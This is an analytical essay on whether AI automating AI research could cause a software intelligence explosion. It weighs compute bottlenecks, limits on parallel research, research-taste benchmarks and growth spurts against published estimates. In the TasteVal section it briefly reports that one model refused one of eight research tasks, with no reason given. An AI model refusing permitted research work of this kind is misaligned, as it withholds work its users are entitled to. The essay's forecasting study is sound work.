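Whitfill and Wu excluded 2024 in case AI was already doing some of the research by then. They checked the results with local wages because rising research productivity may have pushed up both pay and the use of computing. Also allowing for guesswork in the data raises the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 and 0.42. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the dividing line at 1, though it is close enough that it might belong on either side.

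The choice between the two versions has large consequences. With fixed chips and full automation, Whitfill and Wu find that progress explodes under the following conditions, given here in the notation used so far:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | w·r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They therefore consider a software intelligence explosion plausible if σ is 2.58, but not if it is near zero.

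The data are too poor to settle this. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Wages for DeepMind and the early OpenAI come from financial statements, but much of the other wage data comes from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. The price of computing depends on guesses about which chips each company was renting. The most serious problem is that nobody knows how much computing went to research. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The later estimate for the same company and year has experiments using about nine times as much computing as final training runs. The two figures may differ largely because they count different things as training. A constant error would drop out of the equation, but the result would be affected if the ratio of research to training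 compute changed over the years.

The assumption causes a bigger problem for near-frontier experiments. If research always gets a third of training compute, E/T is a third by construction, so the study has no data on how the number of experiments changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why this version accounts for 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for the other. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The version with total compute has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have moved σ from 2.58 to −0.10.

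Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, but the study narrows the disagreement. The extent to which computing limits research depends largely on whether laboratories can learn what they need from experiments that stay small while frontier models grow.

### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson thinks better ideas can make up for scarce computing experiments. With abundant labour, AI researchers could extrapolate from runs that use ever smaller fractions of the laboratory's chips. He also disputes the argument that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but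 it didn't.

But the relevant number may be how many large tests each leading laboratory can run, and that need not have fallen. A company that expands all its computing as fast as its training runs grow can keep running the same number of large tests. Based on 2024 figures, OpenAI's computing for experiments would have been enough for about 900 tests, each using a hundredth of the computing of all its final training runs combined. That is hardly a severe shortage, so the past decade is weak evidence of what a shortage would do.

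Choosing experiments better would also help. AI researchers could design tests more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and optimise the code so that each test takes less computing time. There is some evidence that AI is already good at this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model matched human experts' results with less than half the experimental computing time. Doubling what a laboratory learns from each chip-hour has the same effect in the CES function as doubling E, so it doubles the ceiling too. But designing and choosing experiments well is also what it means for labour to replace computing, so someone who raises σ because AI will choose experiments well can't count the same improvement again as extra experiments. There must also be some limit to how much researchers can learn from one well-chosen test, even if nobody knows where it is.

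Davidson's other replies concern the economic estimates of ρ. Those estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also describe what happens when a factory employs more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods, estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero. Charles Jones suggests that this is because firms need time to invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think fast might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. In Davidson's toy example of the extreme case, an unlimited number of them could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment.

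All this makes factory data a poor basis for estimating ρ, but a formula fitted to twofold changes could just as easily understate the bottleneck at a thousandfold as overstate it. Davidson's own range of −0.2 to 0 also relies on applying the formula that far outside the data. Reorganising AI research would itself take trial and error, including some experiments, so the shortage of computing might slow the reorganisation that is supposed to relieve it.

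Davidson bases his range mainly on a judgement about the maximum speed-up. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He formed this view from conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. He adds that AI can improve by several routes, such as better software around the models or models that generate their own training data. The objection succeeds only if computing limits all of them. A laboratory would choose the route with the weakest bottleneck, so the average σ across all research may be too pessimistic. But that route would have to allow a lot of progress before reaching a limit of its own.

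Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40% after allowing for the compute bottleneck. He defines such an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, that is about ten and a half years of progress in one. A sixfold ceiling on the speed-up rules this out, while a thirtyfold ceiling allows it only if the laboratory gets fairly close to the ceiling and ideas don't become much harder to find on the way.

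### If better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

The discussion so far has treated experimental compute as fixed. But when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Forethought pointed out that past algorithmic improvements made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, research labour and effective experimental compute will both grow during an intelligence explosion, and the limit on progress will rise too.

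The CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment. To see what happens over time, it has to go into the growth equation from Jones, with efficiency acting on each input. Let A multiply AI labour one for one, as before, and let A^e multiply the number of experiments. The exponent e is 0 if better algorithms do nothing for experiments and 1 if they help experiments as much as they help labour. Research effort is then

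R = [w·(A·N)^ρ + (1 − w)·(A^e·E)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If e is 1, A factors out of the brackets and R is proportional to A whatever ρ is, so it doesn't matter whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. The condition for acceleration is r > 1, as in the loop without experiments. If e is less than 1 and σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits R, which then grows like A^e. Progress keeps accelerating only if e·r > 1. With r = 1.2, e has to exceed 0.83.

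When σ = 1, the formula simplifies to plain powers of the inputs, as Jones-style models often use, and R rises as A^(w + e(1 − w)). With labour's weight at one third and the same r, e has to exceed 0.75. The two thresholds are close, so in this setting σ matters much less than e. In a fuller model, research would improve labour and experiments separately. With σ below 1, the returns would then have to be high enough for both, much as Tadepalli's laboratory needs both efficiency and capability.

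Nobody has measured e. It would be close to 1 if the useful experiments tested small changes on models of a fixed ability, since those experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. It would be 0 if each useful experiment had to use a fixed fraction of the laboratory's chips, because better algorithms would make the test model more capable but would not allow more experiments. It could also fall in between, because AI labour depends on how much compute it takes to run models, and most experiments depend on how much it takes to train them.

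If better algorithms will reduce the computing each experiment needs, they also did so in the past, and past research effort then grew faster than the number of chips. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI gave r = 0.96 using raw computing, with no adjustment for efficiency. If efficiency had multiplied experiments one for one during those years, the logarithm of research effort would have grown by about 1.9 a year instead of 1.15, and r would drop to 0.58. Using an r estimated from raw computing and then adding the benefit of more efficient experiments therefore counts that benefit twice.

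The same correction explains the estimate of 0.89 in Whitfill and Wu's last row. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months or so, the price of useful computing fell much faster than the price of chips, so the companies' purchases look like a weaker response to a larger fall in price. The estimate for near-frontier experiments hardly changes, because better algorithms make the test runs and the frontier run more efficient by the same proportion.

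### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments that need less computing are of little use if small models can't show what will work in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to worry that they can't. The paper tries to explain an earlier estimate that training algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

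If the separate effects multiplied, a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design before 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues applied the changes together, it was 7.9 times as efficient. Generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, raise the total to about 76 times. The earlier estimate was nearly 300 times higher than that.

They think scale explains most of the gap. The Transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM, improves faster as computing grows. In their experiments, its advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the switch to early Transformers alone gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and amount of data, whose benefit also depends on scale, multiplies that by 3.7. All the changes together give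 a 3,360-fold gain, and these two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The result matters for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, because much of what looked like steady progress from new ideas may have come from running a few ideas on ever larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern models that differ only in size. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a standard Transformer. They conclude that limits on computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Davidson lowered his estimate of the returns to research for a similar reason. Researchers may have been picking easy gains at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't keep doing if hardware were fixed.

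*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis of published results, is the source of the 22,000-fold estimate and found no sign of such an effect. Models that let algorithms change how performance scales with computing fitted the data no better, and the estimated changes were negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of controlled experiments, but their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure requires extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. They didn't run experiments on training data, and their study doesn't cover reasoning models or the recent growth of reinforcement learning. The effect of scale on the Transformer's advantage looks solid, though the exact share of 88% seems unreliable.

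Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could do worse than its rivals in small models but better in large ones. A laboratory that could run only small tests would discard such a method. Their main example, the Transformer, is less worrying because it already beat its rivals at small scale, and only the size of its lead was misleading. Small tests that rank ideas correctly are still useful, even if researchers can't use them to distinguish good ideas from revolutionary ones.

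Cunningham and colleagues take the dependence on scale to its extreme in a formula for capability C:

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms help only up to the level that the training compute T can make use of. If A = 50 and T = 100, C is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles C to 10,000, but raising A further, to 1,000 or even a million, changes nothing. If the laboratory then doubles its training compute, C quadruples to 40,000, because the extra compute also lets it use more of the algorithmic progress it has already made. Under the usual assumption, C = A·T, raising A to 1,000 would have raised C to 100,000 without any new chips. An explosion in algorithms would therefore produce no explosion in capability until the laboratory had more chips.

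Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the past may be a poor guide. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up. They had no way to test methods meant for computers they didn't have, and little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of computing. Academic groups, which have few chips, do look for such methods to some extent. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for them too, and its results might depend less on scale. But it is unknown how much that search would find, because the best-funded laboratories have not had to try it.

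### The experiment that would help

Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring the bottleneck directly. A laboratory or funder would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve the state of the art. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of company data, which is that successful teams attract both money and talent. They also propose testing whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. The most informative of these tests would require a training run at frontier scale, which very few organisations can afford.

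Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment that measures σ. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned to run such trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed an experiment that randomly varies both labour and computing among the data they wanted, and noted that it would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of human researchers would make it cheaper.

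Agents also make it possible to vary labour enough to estimate σ. With equal weights and fixed computing, doubling the labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 40% if it is 0.83 and by 41% if it is 1. Differences in talent between teams would obscure these gaps. With a hundred times the labour, the same values of σ give 2, 6 and 10 times the effort, and even a rough experiment could detect those differences.

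Some of the tools needed to test whether better ideas can make up for scarce computing exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which an AI agent does research on a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. The experimenter can change the budget and leave everything else the same. Observing how much computing agents use is no substitute for such an experiment. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their computing budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs even when the agent and the model were held constant, but an agent may carry on for longer because its search is already going well. METR (2026) compared what humans and agents achieve per dollar when speeding up the training of a small language model. Its measure adds up the costs of labour, AI use and experiments, so it doesn't show how far one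 can replace another.

An experiment with agents would also be limited, because it would measure σ on small problems, and much of the disagreement is about whether small problems are enough. The cheapest option on Cunningham and colleagues' list is a survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Managers at the largest laboratories know what frontier experiments are worth. But different values of σ are hardest to tell apart when inputs only double, and no manager yet has experience with a hundred times the staff.

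## More researchers, better researchers and working in parallel

The formulas so far treat research labour as a single number. A researcher who gets ten times as much done as a colleague counts as ten colleagues, so people and AI systems can be added together. This also implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, and drops this assumption for tasks that weaker systems can't do but keeps it for other tasks. So once AI can do a task, ten times as many copies are worth the same as copies that are ten times better at it.

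More researchers can sometimes make up for less skilled ones. Suppose an excellent researcher has an even chance of finding a certain improvement within a year, and a student has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If students work independently, 693 of them together also have an even chance. But suppose the improvement combines three insights that are useless separately, and a student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each. One student's chance of finding all three is then one in a billion, and matching the excellent researcher takes 693 million students. Far fewer are needed if each insight brings a measurable gain by itself, because whoever finds it can pass it on. Finding the insights one after another, 693 students would then need about 1.4 years on average for each, or a little over four years for all three. Large numbers help most where researchers can recognise partial progress, though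 even there one step may have to wait for another.

Researchers usually need experiments to recognise progress. If only one of 693 proposals is any good, a laboratory may have to test hundreds to find it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory limited by experimental compute should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers, because they would use chips that could run experiments instead. This conclusion goes too far if the AI researchers also write the code or stop failing runs early. But it seems right about ideas alone, since a laboratory that can't test the ideas it already has gains little from more of them.

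### A million researchers for one year

The growth equation does allow for duplicated work, through a λ below 1. If research effort is constant and efficiency starts at 1, integrating the equation gives

A^β = 1 + β · δ · R^λ · t

Efficiency depends on research effort R and time t only through R^λ·t. With λ = 0.6, a thousand researchers get as far in one year as a single researcher would in 63 years, and a million get as far as one would in about 4,000. This holds however quickly ideas get harder to find.

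An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person is more like one researcher working for a thousand years, because it doesn't repeat its own work. Counting it as a thousand researchers would understate what it can do, at least while it is thinking and not waiting for results.

As long as λ is constant, though, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 in a calculation for the whole economy. With that value, if the efficiency of AI algorithms now triples every year, about a million times today's research effort would double their efficiency in ten minutes. The paper also considers a much harsher rule, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from a thousand researchers to a million then just doubles the growth rate, which still has no upper limit.

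Cunningham and colleagues allow λ to vary. Their condition for acceleration uses only its current value, so it can hold at one level of effort and fail at a higher one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more optimistic about adding researchers. It describes the growing difficulty of research as "perhaps only a minor friction" once AI systems are useful researchers, because a developer could then get more research just by adding effective compute. That conclusion depends on being able to use all the extra researchers at once.

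### How much effort research can absorb

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that at any given moment there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up research. His example is a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. However many of today's engineers join the project, they will not double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over. With better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, they could do more of this work in parallel.

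Trammell therefore sets effective research effort equal to either raw effort or the amount of effort that current methods can divide, coordinate and recombine, whichever is smaller. He calls these methods parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project make good use of more computing.

To put this into the growth equation, let M be the most effort that current methods can absorb, and suppose that M rises with efficiency as A^φ. Then

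g = δ · min(R, M)^λ · A^(−β)

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, raw effort R rises in proportion to A. If φ is at least 1, M keeps up with it in the long run and progress accelerates if λ > β, as before. If φ is below 1, M eventually becomes the smaller quantity. The growth rate then changes in proportion to A^(φλ − β), so acceleration requires

φ · λ > β, or φ · r > 1

Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology keeps up with raw effort, the explosion is unchanged. If it falls behind but improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising. The table adds a fourth, in which M rises more slowly still. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and assumes that M is already the limit and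 that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month.

| Rise in M each time efficiency doubles | Outcome | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months for ten doublings | Months for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Unchanged explosion | 0.93 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 87% | Slower explosion | 0.97 | 8.9 | 37 |
| 78% | Steady exponential growth | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 41% | Slowing growth | 1.15 | 20 | no limit |

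Estimates of r are still useful. If r is below 1, there is no explosion however well researchers can work in parallel. If it is above 1, the outcome also depends on φ, which nobody has measured. But the first three rows differ by only two and a half months over the first thousandfold improvement.

The limit on parallel work may also take a long time to matter. Suppose current methods could absorb a thousand times today's research effort, and M rose only with the square root of efficiency. Raw effort would catch up with M only after efficiency had risen a millionfold. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the more important constraint. That would explain why the limit hardly shows up in historical data, and it would mean that we can learn little about the limit from those data.

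### Steps that have to follow one another

Part of the limit comes from experiments. Training a model is a long series of small updates, each starting from the result of the last. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) shows that, in computation generally, some problems consist of dependent steps that extra processors can't speed up efficiently. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments side by side, but Trammell points out that shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips.

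Experiments also depend on one another. If a project needs ten rounds of three days each, and each result determines what to test next, it takes a month. A laboratory with plenty of chips could try to run the later rounds in advance by guessing how the earlier ones will turn out. If each experiment has four possible results that call for different follow-ups, covering every possible sequence over ten rounds takes almost 350,000 experiments instead of ten. Parallel work can replace a few rounds, but the number of experiments soon becomes impractical.

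Working in parallel makes more sense when each attempt is cheap. In the 1950s, the American research organisation RAND found that running competing Air Force development projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages, a finding that Nelson (1959) modelled in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. An AI laboratory could likewise try hundreds of ideas at once on small models, but it would have to choose among them before the large training runs.

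The rest of the limit comes from coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell expects this to be much easier for AI than for people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs, so M could jump when AI replaces human researchers. AI researchers presumably also won't leave to start a competitor.

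However, copies of the same model tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI systems are much less diverse than a human team of the same size. He expects developers to be able to make them more diverse eventually, because artificial neural networks are easier to change than brains. Until they do, a λ estimated from human researchers may be too high for a workforce of copies.

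### Experiments with many agents

Nobody has yet measured well how the pace of AI research rises with the number of AI researchers. The closest studies give teams of AI agents a programming or optimisation problem. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce existing software. For pandoc, a document converter, their version passed 34% of the tests with one agent, 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024.

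Larger teams were also faster. Eight agents first exceeded 30% at the 90-minute checkpoint, and 128 agents at the 30-minute one. Sixteen times as many agents needed a third of the time, which would correspond to a λ of about 0.4. This figure is very rough because the checkpoints were half an hour apart. Reproducing a known program is probably also easier to divide up than research, because what the finished product has to do is clear from the start.

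*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that using parallel agents raised the cost of writing a program severalfold but improved the program's score only slightly. It links the improvement to more self-checking, starting with an empty conversation and dividing the code into modules. A single agent can also check its work more or start a new session, so some of the improvement may not come from working in parallel.

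*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) includes a task closer to AI research, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. Four agents did no better on it than one. Four did beat one on the study's three other tasks, by 21% in one case, but on that task they improved by only 1.2% during the second half of their budget. Letting agents communicate didn't prevent such plateaus. On another task, a team that communicated and periodically discarded its agents' old sessions finished 15% ahead of agents working separately. This is a small example of better organisation helping AI agents achieve more together, but a result from four agents may not hold for a million.

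*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula relating the performance of AI research agents to how many there are and how long they work. The fit is close, but the formula is built so that performance approaches perfection as the number of agents grows, however little time they have. This rules out the kind of limit Trammell describes, so the close fit is no evidence against such a limit.

Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give ever larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. If λ is constant, every tenfold increase in the number of agents multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor. If the pace is nearing a ceiling, that factor falls towards 1.

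The test period would have to be short, because larger groups also use up the easy improvements sooner, which over a longer period would look like duplication. Each group would also need compute for experiments in proportion to its size, or a shortage of chips could look like poor coordination. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the ceiling moves.

### Better choices instead of more researchers

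Better research taste could ease limits that adding researchers can't. Models of AI research usually represent taste as a multiplier on experiments, equivalent to extra experimental compute. Taste can also reduce the number of rounds. A researcher who skips half the dead ends in the month-long project finishes in about two weeks, whereas extra researchers with ordinary taste would still have to wait for all ten rounds.

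The growth equation shows how much taste would have to improve to keep progress accelerating. Suppose that experiments set the pace, so that doubling taste doubles the growth rate, and that taste rises with efficiency as A^θ. Once M is the limit, the condition becomes

θ + φ · λ > β

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, growth slows if M rises by only 41% each time efficiency doubles (φ = 0.5), but accelerates if taste also improves by more than 15% per doubling. Even if M stayed constant, a 41% improvement in taste per doubling would keep growth steady, and a larger improvement would make it accelerate.

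Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure part of this ability. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model, fine-tuning existing models and modelling human preferences. They keep these tasks secret but have published a similar one. It involves picking 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The AI model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

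For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task and compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks and completed the rest, but leaving that task out for every model hardly changed the result. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

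The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores after 40 hours have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models therefore reach a given result much sooner, but their final scores haven't improved at the same pace. This is partly what we would expect to see if there were diminishing returns within each task.

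A rough calculation shows that acceleration can depend on whether the doubling time is three months or 14. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, their product doubles every 3.2 months. If taste depends on that product, a three-month doubling time makes θ about 1.1, enough for acceleration in the example above even if M never rises. The older 14-month doubling time makes θ about 0.23, which is enough only if M keeps rising too. When Jaffe and Sherburn used their recent trend in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the chance of an explosion driven by taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and the trend is weak evidence for it because it is less than a year old.

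### What TasteVal leaves out

Every attempt uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. But research sometimes requires both skills at once. A researcher who reads the raw logs may notice that a promising result comes from a bug, and an original method is useless in TasteVal if the coding agent can't implement it. To test whether splitting the work held models back, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do everything itself. Its efficiency was 0.80 times that of the experts, compared with 0.84 under the split, so the split made little difference, at least for this model.

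TasteVal also doesn't count the computing that models use to think. In a real laboratory, thinking and experiments have to share the same chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient and total cost rose by 53%. The interval for that gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed if it lets a model predict their results, and models are getting better at this. Their prediction errors are now about halfway between those of a simple guess and the minimum that random variation allows.

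The tasks are much tidier than most research because they need only one chip and have quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of both models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

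None of the 540 official submissions by AI models that they classified contained a component new to the literature, and the experts didn't invent anything either. This could mean that models are good at adapting known methods and poor at inventing new ones, but it may be due as much to how little anyone can invent with 40 hours on one chip. If sustained progress eventually requires new kinds of ideas, the three-month trend could slow before taste has made up for the limits on parallel work.

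The benchmark also gives every participant the problem to solve, but choosing a worthwhile problem is a large part of research taste. Anthropic has a separate benchmark, TASTE, with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair, and an AI's score depends on how often it agrees with them. Other human researchers agree with these choices about 77% of the time. An AI with much better judgement than the experienced researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, and finding out who was right would require carrying out both proposals.

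## Accelerations that stop

Better AI may help with some parts of building a model much more than with others. Progress can then speed up abruptly for months or years, as if an explosion were starting, and slow down again once most of the remaining work is the kind AI doesn't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI's uneven abilities make it likely.

### When AI improves only one component

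Suppose a training run has two necessary parts, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the computing they use adds up. If A₁ is the efficiency of pretraining and A₂ that of reinforcement learning, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI improves only reinforcement learning, and each part uses 50 units of computing at first. A tenfold improvement in A₂ lowers the total from 100 units to 55, and a hundredfold improvement lowers it to 50.5. Even unlimited progress on reinforcement learning would at most double overall efficiency. The arithmetic is the same as for complementary research tasks, although here the bottleneck is in the product.

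A long spurt requires AI to improve nearly everything. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 99 units and pretraining uses one, and AI labour grows in proportion to overall efficiency. The table uses λ = 0.6 and the optimistic β = 0.2. These values would produce an explosion if AI improved both parts.

| Overall efficiency (start = 1) | Reinforcement learning's share of computing | Growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 1) |
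|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 4 | 96% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 25 | 75% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 50% | 2.1 |
| 90 | 10% | 0.4 |

Growth accelerates until efficiency has risen 25-fold, then slows, and efficiency can never rise more than 100-fold. The share in the middle column is also the passthrough, the percentage by which overall efficiency rises when A₂ rises by 1%. Raising A₂ adds AI labour, but it also makes the next improvement harder and lowers the passthrough. Growth therefore accelerates only while the passthrough is above (1 + β)/(1 + λ), which is 75% here. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 94%, and the acceleration ends after about a sixfold gain. If the two parts start out equal, the passthrough is below the threshold from the beginning. AI's help may still bring a burst of progress, but growth slows from the start.

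A forecaster who saw only the first tenfold gain would see growth more than double and might well expect the acceleration to continue. The warning sign is in the middle column, which a laboratory could measure by recording how much computing each part of training uses. If AI also learned to improve pretraining, the acceleration could resume.

A component can also reach its own limit. Kernels are low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, it can become at most twice as fast. Halving the waste raises its efficiency to 75%, a 1.5-fold speedup. Halving the remaining waste gives a further 1.17-fold speedup, and a third halving gives only 1.07-fold. Other algorithms have far more room to improve. Algorithmic progress has cut the training time for a GPT-2-level model about 700-fold since 2019.

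Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where changes are easy to test, such as making trained models run faster, and least in designing new architectures. Kernels are both easy to test and close to their performance limit, so rapid early gains there would be a poor guide to later progress.

### Picking the low apples

The components above differ in how much AI can improve them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual improvements, which it represents as apples on a tree. People can eventually reach every apple. AI picks faster for the same money, but only up to a certain height. Once it has picked all the apples within its reach, it can't pick more until there is a more capable model.

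Let h be the share of improvements within AI's reach, x the spending on people and y the spending on AI. The rates p and q measure how quickly human and AI spending find the improvements that are left. The share still on the tree is

h·e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1 − h)·e^(−p·x)

Suppose AI can reach only 40% of the improvements but finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with q = 1 for AI and p = 0.1 for people per $1,000. Spending $1,000 on AI finds 25% of all the improvements, compared with 10% for people. After about $5,100 is spent on each, both have found about 40%. After $20,000, people have found 86% and AI is still at 40%. At that point, more spending on people would still find new improvements, but another AI run would add almost nothing.

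A laboratory should switch from AI to people after spending $1,800, because people then find more improvements per extra dollar than AI does. AI is still well ahead in total at that point, having found a third of the improvements, which would have cost just over $4,000 in human labour. People then find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar as before, so AI moves the laboratory ahead once without changing its later pace.

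The usual growth equation can't produce this pattern, because it describes the state of the technology with a single number, A. Two laboratories with equally efficient algorithms may be in very different positions if one has already found every improvement its AI can find.

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) observes that AI can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Few tasks fall in between, so a laboratory might get a lot of value from AI agents and still spend little on them. The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to internal coding has grown a hundredfold, which suggests that laboratories do find more to spend on. Some of that growth may come from AI helping human researchers, however, which Cunningham's model leaves out.

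The feedback loop begins when the improvements that AI picks also raise the next model's reach. Suppose a rise in reach exposes ten new improvements, which together raise the next model's reach by 1.2 times the original rise. Each generation then gains more than the last. If the same rise exposes only eight improvements, the factor is 0.96 and the gains shrink. This factor resembles Burtsev's reproduction number, except that it depends on how many improvements lie just above the current reach, so an acceleration could start where there are many and stop where there are few.

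### What the data should look like

If the model is right, each new AI system should bring a quick burst of improvements, then a plateau until its successor arrives. This pattern may not be visible in a chart of the whole field, because companies release models often and keep changing the software around them, human discoveries expose new improvements for AI to find, and AI also helps people with their own work. So smooth overall progress is not evidence against the model. A better test is to keep the AI system fixed and increase its budget.

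METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR wanted to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget below which AI would make more progress than people for the same money, and above which it would make less.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. It also had a language model guess the effort behind every record, and scaled those guesses up because they were too low for the six. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost barely changed while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. That implies a β near zero over one doubling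 of speed, though METR doubts it would stay near zero over a wider range.

Six AI models then started from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and experiments. METR reran the results afterwards to weed out lucky ones. The apparent progress of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, vanished. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The figures for the best two depend heavily on what human progress costs:

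| Model | Speed-up | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | At $2,500 per 1% | At $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

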